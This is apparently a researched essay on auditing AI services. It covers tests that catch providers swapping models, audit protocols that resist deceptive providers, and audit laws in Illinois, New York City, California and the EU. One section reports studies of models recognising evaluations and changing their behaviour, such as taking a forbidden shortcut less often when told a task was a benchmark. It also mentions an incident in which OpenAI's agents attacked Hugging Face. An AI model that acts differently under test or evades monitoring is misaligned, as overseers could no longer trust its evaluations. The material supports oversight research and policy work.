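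A provider can easily block this kind of monitoring. Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. The method also can't distinguish a change in the model's weights from a change in the chips it runs on. Adding a filter that blocked only certain payslips would probably not change the reply to "x". Tracking is therefore most useful as a cheap way for an auditor to decide when to run a fuller test.

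### Providers that try to avoid detection

A provider that notices the letter "x" arriving every hour could answer it with the original model and send everyone else's requests to a cheaper one. It could treat well-known benchmark questions the same way.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that is harder for the service to detect. It uses ordinary questions from real users and sends each one to the service only once. For each question, the auditor also generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. She scores every answer by how low its tokens typically rank among the copy's predictions for the next token, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100.

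If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 questions the ranks should spread evenly. If a different model is answering, the ranks tend to bunch together, and a standard statistical test measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rate. For models with a hidden system prompt that weakened their safeguards, the average was between 86 and 90 per cent. For copies rounded to 4 bits per weight, it was between 39 and 64 per cent, which was better than model equality testing in each case. But for 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was about 5 per cent, no better than the false alarm rate.

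The rank-based test was also less likely to flag a service over trivial differences. When one company's service for a Mistral model left out a space at the start of each answer, model equality testing flagged the service every time, while the rank-based test rarely did.

The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, so she can check a company that hosts an open-weight model, but she can check a closed model only if the provider lends her the weights. Zhu and colleagues also did not try their rank-based test against a provider that knows how it works. Cai and colleagues had concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider in every setting. The rank-based test makes evasion harder, but it doesn't overturn that conclusion.

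### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation uses the chip itself to certify what it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter.

When the provider loads its software and weights, the system computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. A customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one that the auditor recorded. The bank could refuse to send an application until the two match. A provider can publish a fingerprint without revealing the weights, so the check also works for closed models.

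The slowdown from this protection seems bearable. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected chip produced 3 per cent fewer tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The largest models run across many chips, where the slowdown might differ.

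Attestation can prove that particular software used particular weights to produce an answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right or the model fair, since a biased model can also have a valid fingerprint. It covers only what the provider loads into the sealed area, so if the system prompt, a filter or the bank's lending handbook is on another machine, someone can change it without changing the fingerprint. The customer also has to check the signature on the connection she uses, which a loan applicant who deals only with the bank cannot do.

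The arrangement moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer. The provider still has physical possession of the machine, so the guarantee holds only if the chip resists tampering. Outsiders must also be able to examine the software in the sealed area, or they will not know what the fingerprint represents. All of this requires the provider's cooperation.

Cryptographers can prove mathematically, without relying on the chip, that a given model produced an answer. But Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too slow for a commercial service.

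### Do auditors get the same answers as users?

A company can also leave its system unchanged and treat only the auditor differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, which gave a false impression of how well it filtered scams in general.

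A company can answer all of an auditor's questions honestly and still change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The auditor sends a set of inputs, and the company answers them truthfully. After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers to those inputs. The auditor cannot detect the switch by repeating the questions, because the answers will be the same.

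Suppose that she is measuring the approval rate for men minus the approval rate for women, which can lie anywhere between −1 and +1. She wants to know how widely this gap could vary after the audit. For a model flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the paper proves that

range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited)

Suppose the bank has 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants. The auditor checks 1,000 of each and finds that the bank approved half of both groups. The formula gives 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. The bank could approve every unchecked man and refuse every unchecked woman, approving 9,500 men and 500 women in total, a gap of 0.90 in approval rates. It could also do the reverse, for a gap of −0.90. These two extremes are 1.8 apart.

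The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group but not on which people, so no way of choosing them gives her a better guarantee than a random sample. The paper extends this result to models that can fit any audit set up to a certain size and follow a different rule elsewhere with few errors.

No real bank would refuse every woman, if only because it would lose good customers, so the 1.8 is a worst case. The proof concerns models that give yes-or-no answers, which includes a language model that approves or refuses loans. Such a model is far more flexible than those in the paper's experiments, where the auditor checked a tenth of each dataset. Flexible models based on decision trees came close to the worst case on two of the three datasets, while simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger ones.

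A new random sample taken after the switch would reveal the bank's new behaviour if the bank could not tell the sample from ordinary applications. Godinot and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that regulators need more than black-box access.

### How few lies it takes

The 2026 paper considers a company that lies during the audit itself. It keeps its unfair model for real users and changes some of the answers it sends to the auditor. If the auditor allows a certain gap between two groups, the number of answers the company must change is at least

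(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose the auditor submits 500 applications from men and 500 from women. The bank's system approves 310 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 0.12, and the auditor tolerates 0.05. The bank needs to change

(0.12 − 0.05) × 500 = 35 answers

If a bank is audited on its answers for 500 men and 500 women, and it falsely reports 35 of the refused women as approved, the women's approval rate rises from 50 to 57 per cent and the bank passes, with only 3.5 per cent of its answers falsified. With 900 men and 100 women, 7 false answers would be enough.

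The auditor can set traps by including some applications whose real outcome she already knows, for example because the applicants showed her their letters. Computer scientists call such entries canaries. If the bank changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance that she catches at least one lie is about

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that a canary looks like any other entry to the bank. If the bank cannot recognise any of them, q is 1. With 35 false answers in 1,000, ten canaries catch the bank 30 per cent of the time and fifty catch it 83 per cent of the time. It is important that the other applications are real too. If the auditor invented them, the bank could simply tell the truth about every applicant in its records.

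The canaries also have to stay secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study auditors who use what they know about a task to judge whether a company's answers are plausible. The paper proves that a company that knows the auditor's standard can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Some fair set of answers must meet the standard, because otherwise an honest and fair company would fail, so the company can send that set. An auditor who relies on a public dataset therefore gets little protection. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend private data, and add that auditors usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a company time to prepare.

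### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol hides from a bank which of its answers an auditor will look at. The auditor and the bank first agree on a large set of applications, say 5,000 from men and 5,000 from women. The bank runs all of them through its system, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits the bank to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then picks 500 of the men's applications and 500 of the women's at random and retrieves only the answers to those.

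She does this with private information retrieval. For each answer she wants, her software encrypts a list of zeros with a single 1 at that answer's position in the table. The bank's software combines the encrypted list with the table and returns an encrypted result, without being able to decrypt the list or the result. The auditor decrypts the result and gets only the answer she wanted, and the bank does not learn which one it was. In the paper's measurements, a query on a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds. The bank does not have to modify its model.

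The bank can still lie, but now it has to falsify the table without knowing where the auditor will look. Reducing the gap from 0.12 to 0.05 across the whole table takes 0.07 × 5,000 = 350 changes. Even then the bank would pass only about half the time, because a random sample from a table with a gap of 0.05 is roughly as likely to come out above that figure as below it. If the bank removed the gap entirely, with 600 changes, it would pass about nine times in ten. (An honest bank with no gap at all would also fail about one audit in ten, which suggests that 500 people per group is too few for so strict a tolerance.)

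A computer can alter 600 entries as easily as 35, so the larger number of changes is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. How often a canary catches the bank depends on the share of answers that are false. The 350 changes are 3.5 per cent of the table, the same share as in an ordinary audit, and ten canaries catch the bank 30 per cent of the time. The share rises only if the bank overcorrects to be safe. With 600 changes it is 6 per cent, and ten canaries catch the bank 46 per cent of the time.

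The paper's experiments, which simulated a company that wanted to hide half of its gap, fit this explanation. Against the new protocol, the company made about as many changes as it would need to remove the whole gap, and detection rates roughly doubled.

| Data and groups compared | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, new protocol | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Caught with 50 canaries, new protocol |
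|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending predictions, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol did badly on the hateful posts because the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the data and the gap was tiny.

The paper also gives a formula for a number of changes that is enough to let a company pass with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that fewer changes would fail. In the bank's case, a 95 per cent chance of passing would require a safety margin of 0.13, which is more than the tolerance, so the formula gives no usable answer.

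The protocol assumes that a regulator can compel the bank to take part and that the agreed applications resemble real ones. If none of the applications come from people with several part-time jobs, the protocol won't detect whether the bank treats such people badly. The calculations also assume one fixed yes-or-no answer per application, but a language model may decide the same case differently on different days. The bank would have to fix the model's settings or run each case several times.

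### Does the model behave differently in a test?

Test results can be misleading even when the provider is honest and serves the right model to everyone, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often note this explicitly, speculate about what the evaluation is testing and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

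A model that suspects a test does not necessarily act differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test.

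The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, upwards if the description was correct and downwards if it was wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about finishing the job might push past a warning that it would otherwise respect.

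A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 per cent). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. The result may also be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line both revealed the benchmark and hinted at what it measured.

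These findings mean that a test score can be too good or too bad, and an outsider can't tell which from the score. They also weaken the statistical guarantees from large numbers of tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. But suppose the model recognised 90 per cent of those as tests and might have behaved differently otherwise. Then only 1,000 tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises to 0.3 per cent. Even this assumes that the model's stated reasoning shows every test it recognised.

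The problem is less serious for a system that assesses loan applications, because an application looks much the same in a test as in real life, and the bank can replay real ones with the names changed. Alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often place it in unusual situations that are far harder to stage convincingly, such as an opportunity to sabotage a power grid.

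Comparing tests with real use is the most direct remedy. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real deployments and simulated deployments alongside fixed tests. But the comparison requires records of what the model did for actual users, which an outsider with black-box access does not have. Monitoring may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems monitorable appeared to be weakening.

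### What access to weights, logs and staff adds

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Access to the weights helps most with auditing, while logs are essential for monitoring and investigation.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model on her own machines, where the provider cannot see her questions or alter the answers. She can also record the fingerprint and check the live service against it, or use the copy as the reference for a rank-based test. Fine-tuning the copy can show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. To test the loan system, she would also need the bank's system prompt, filters and tools, because without them she would be testing a different configuration.

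Logs record how the system treated real people. With the bank's full decision records, an auditor can calculate the gap between men and women without sending any test applications. She can also see whether the system gave auditors special treatment. But the bank keeps the logs, so it could delete or edit entries. The bank could make tampering harder by regularly depositing a cryptographic digest of the log with a third party, and the auditor could compare a sample of entries with the letters applicants received. Logs also cannot reveal failures that have not happened yet, even if they are complete and accurate.

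Staff can tell an auditor things no test would reveal, such as which results the company left out of its report or why it changed a filter. The standard test scores for OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o didn't show the expert testers' unease, but an auditor might have heard about it by talking to them. Staff can be mistaken or reluctant to criticise their employer, so their accounts are best used to decide what to test next.

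An auditor cannot read a model's future behaviour from its weights, but interpretability researchers can identify some internal patterns and change them to see what happens. An auditor might find a pattern that tracks an applicant's sex, suppress it and check whether the loan decisions change. If they do, she has good evidence of discrimination. If they don't, the model may still be inferring sex in some way she has not found. She could also try to suppress the patterns that appear when a model recognises a test, but she could not be sure she had found them all.

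The same limit applies to hidden behaviour that someone planted. If the loan model approves any application that contains a particular phrase, the weights encode that behaviour, but the auditor may not know what to look for. The logs would help only if someone had already used the phrase, and the staff could help only if one of them knew about it.

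## Who should audit, with what access, and how long should the result count?

Outsiders can learn a great deal from a provider's weights, logs and staff, but only if someone has a right to examine them. A provider can't give that right to every loan applicant, so legislatures have begun to give it to auditors. An audit's value depends on what it covers, what the auditor could see, who paid her, and whether the system has changed since.

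### What an audit can certify

People use the word "audit" for at least three different exercises.

| Subject of the audit | What the auditor can certify | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model | One configuration gave certain results in certain tests | Other versions, later changes, or flaws the tests missed |
| A company's practices | Its security, staffing and release decisions meet some standard | A well-run company can still release a flawed model |
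| Compliance with the company's own published framework | The company did what it promised | The promises may be too weak |

None of these covers the bank's lending prompt or its treatment of applicants with several jobs, so the loan system needs its own audit.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors of leading developers should judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test the flagship model while staff use a riskier one internally, or test a configuration that the company later changes by adding a tool or relaxing a filter. Safe parts can also be unsafe in combination, for instance when a model refuses a harmful request in one conversation but helps a user who splits it between two. A company may also guard its public interface well but store its weights carelessly,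 so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

But a wider audit leaves less time for each model. A bank that wants to know whether a model reads payslips correctly will learn little from a favourable report on the provider's management.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, those above the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Each must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

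The statute the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to one section, which covers the developer's safety framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the deadlines for reporting incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor can still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them.

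Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may choose and pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though few such standards exist yet for frontier AI.

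The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The statute doesn't mention model weights, test access or staff interviews, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they were necessary materials. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. If they ask for more access, the developer can still redact trade secrets, so officials may never see the full report.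 The developer must still keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Only the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

### Does the Illinois audit check safety?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls the new duty a "compliance audit", which is closer to the law's text.

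Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model with 200 questions about biological weapons and to release any that answers fewer than 40 correctly. The auditor can certify that the developer ran the test, counted the correct answers honestly and followed the rule. She has no duty to judge whether 40 is a safe limit or whether the questions are any good. Her recommendations are about how the developer could comply better. It is also easier to certify a company that promises little, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

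A compliance audit is still useful. It can reveal that a company skipped a test to meet a launch date, and a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined. The assessment of internal controls also goes somewhat beyond checking whether the company kept its promises.

Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models themselves for catastrophic risk. The state Senate passed this provision in July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. Negotiators had not agreed by early December, and the bill dies if both chambers don't pass it by 5 January 2027.

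California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which aims to help the state implement this approach, defends it as a way to gather evidence before legislators write detailed rules that might soon be obsolete. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

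### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required audits for longer than any of these states. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

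The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 310 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, the women's ratio is 0.50 / 0.62, or about 0.81. The law sets no minimum, so an employer complies by publishing the figure, however bad it is. (A federal guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination.)

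Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Some of the employers without a posted report may have had no such tool, and an outsider can't distinguish them from employers that broke the law. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity.

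The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline about such tools, three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department.

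Illinois has avoided the worst of New York's problem. Its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue rather than on how much a tool influences a decision. The duty will cover only a few companies, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. A missing audit should therefore be easy to notice, but a poor one will be harder to spot, especially if officials see only a redacted report. If a legislature extended audits to every bank that uses AI for lending, it would face the same problem as New York unless it required all of them to register their systems.

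### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. A level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an audit could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Access to models and systems | Access to the company | Time and rough cost |
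|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart, a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, all safeguards removable | Safety documents, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more |
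| AAL-3, high | Full internals of every model, training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

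At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's account of how it trained and deployed the model. She can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps in the documents. She would probably miss an ability that only a skilled tester could draw out, and she would not know about a model the company hadn't mentioned.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it reported only favorable results, and interviews staff to learn whether they follow the written procedures. She also checks statistically that customers get the model she audited. These checks should expose carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive her could still hide a whole system.

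An AAL-3 audit is meant to detect most deception. The auditor accounts for how the company used its computing power, because a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Someone other than the company must pay her, and an oversight body can inspect her work. The company could still fool her by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Auditors would cut open a sample of chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting unaccounted-for computing power. The paper suggests that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

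In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. But in October, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) still described AI evaluators as a new class of professionals, and no American state yet requires even AAL-1.

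The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any level. Its auditor will read internal documents that an AAL-1 auditor might never see, but has no explicit right to test the model, a right that even AAL-1 includes.

Many of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from a large market for audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but its description of what each kind of access reveals doesn't depend on that recommendation.

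### Who pays the auditor?

CalMatters reports that AI evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. The Illinois statute forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the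 measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeat measurements would also be harder to use for AI, because two auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a company takes safety seriously, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get the same number.

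A state could still adopt the central fund fairly easily. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and it could collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an auditor overlooks a serious risk, but some exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body, modelled on the American board that oversees accountants, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

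Independence is difficult in such a small field. An auditor with only three developers as clients may get a third of her income from each and be reluctant to lose any of them. People also move between research, industry and government. By the time Carnegie published its report in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. All three had finished their work on the report before moving. But a long waiting period for every such move would leave few experts to hire.

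California is building a supply of AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A California Assembly committee's analysis of one of them, written before it passed, described a commission that would set one standard for legal compliance and another for systems that go substantially beyond it, and would have procedures for suspending auditors. A registry and standards do not in themselves require any company to have an audit.

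### The Assure Act

A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers, defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

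Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also argues that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

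The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. An evaluator who works inside a company can see decisions as staff make them, which an annual visitor can't. But she may come to share her colleagues' assumptions, so rotation would matter at AI companies too. If the state assigns evaluators, it could choose badly or use them to put pressure on a company it dislikes.

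The bill is very early in the legislative process and could change a great deal. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, reports that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and that its backers include the speaker of the Assembly and the state's attorney general. Congress could also block it. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it.

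### Auditors inside the company and in Brussels

A company can also audit itself. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that every frontier AI developer should have an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

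Internal auditors work at the company all year and need no new access to confidential information. When OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o, an internal auditor could have asked before the launch why nobody had followed up. But the company pays internal auditors' salaries, and outsiders rarely see their reports. Internal audit is therefore a good way for a board to find problems, but the public learns little from it. An outside auditor can read the internal reports and check whether managers acted on them.

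Public officials avoid the payment problem almost entirely. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do this to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as disobeying an order to withdraw a model.

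These powers are stronger than those of any Illinois auditor, but the office may not have enough people to use them widely. In 2025, the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so even if half the staff worked only on general-purpose models, there would be about two people for each company. Article 92 helps by allowing the Commission to appoint outside experts, but they would come from the same small pool and may have worked for the companies they examine.

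### Is deep access worth the cost and the risk?

Outsiders would need less privileged access if companies published more. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The index added some harder indicators and new companies, so the lower average doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive.

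The index measures whether a company discloses something but doesn't check that the disclosure is true. Some facts should stay secret, such as exactly how a filter detects requests about nerve agents, so an auditor has to see things that the public can't.

Each additional person with access could leak a company's secrets. An auditor who works for several rival companies would hold secrets from all of them, which makes her an attractive target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

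Several precautions reduce this risk without keeping the auditor out. She can work on the company's premises, or the company can show the most sensitive material to only some members of her team. She can also run her tests in a sealed computing environment from which she can't copy the weights. The environment should also hide her questions from the company, which could otherwise train its next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such arrangement.

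In favor of audits, Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American governments found safety problems that developers then fixed. A shared audit can also save money. If 500 banks each spent $20,000 evaluating the same model, they would spend $10 million in total, about ten times the estimated minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. Each bank would still have to test its own loan system, but it could start from better information.

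It seems reasonable to give an auditor only the access she needs to settle the claim she is checking. She can check whether the company followed its release procedure by reading records and talking to staff, without access to the weights. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, she needs at least a version with the filters and safety training removed. Only a few claims, such as the claim that no secret training run took place, justify an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

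### When should an audit expire?

The simplest rule is for every audit result to expire after a fixed term. Illinois and New York City both chose one year. Everyone can plan for the date, and the repeat audit catches slow changes in a company's staff and habits that nobody would report as an event. But a model can change in much less than a year, as Facchini's repeated audits showed.

Suppose a provider makes k significant changes a year, at unpredictable times. The chance that the audited version is still running after t years is e^(−kt), and the average share of the year for which the audit describes the current version is

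(1 − e^(−k)) / k

If a system changes four times a year, an annual certificate would describe the version in use for only about three months.

The second option is to require a new audit whenever the system changes. This directs effort to where it is needed, but somebody has to decide which changes count, which raises the same difficulties as deciding what is a substantial modification. It could also be expensive, since four full AAL-2 audits a year would cost at least $4 million. A provider might delay a security fix to avoid paying for another audit. A short retest of whatever the change could have affected would usually be enough.

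Continuous monitoring would detect changes soonest. An auditor could query the service every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. But if each of these 8,760 yearly checks had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, she would get about 438 false alarms a year. Reducing the chance to about 0.01 per cent would bring the expected number below one, but it would also make small changes harder to detect. Monitoring also works only for things a computer can measure, so it won't reveal that a company has stopped listening to its safety team.

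| Rule | What the provider would do | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Commission an audit every year and publish its expiry date | Audit the loan system every year and check that the provider's audit is current |
| New audit after a change | Say in advance which changes count, announce them and have the new version tested | Run a fixed set of applications before accepting the new version or changing its own prompt, tools or filters |
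| Continuous monitoring | Give the auditor a live record of configuration changes and incidents | Track refusal rates for each group and investigate sudden shifts |

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for the rest. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. This is better than cancelling a whole audit. If the provider replaces a filter, a finding about the bank's refusal rates should lapse, but a finding about how the provider guards its weights can stand.

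For findings to lapse automatically, the bank has to know which system produced each decision. The provider would attach a signed code for its current configuration to every response, similar to the number that identifies approved software in a car. The bank would store this code with the application, along with the time, the versions of its own lending prompt, handbook, filters and tools, and a copy of any stored note the model used. The audit report would list the combinations of provider configuration and bank versions it covered.

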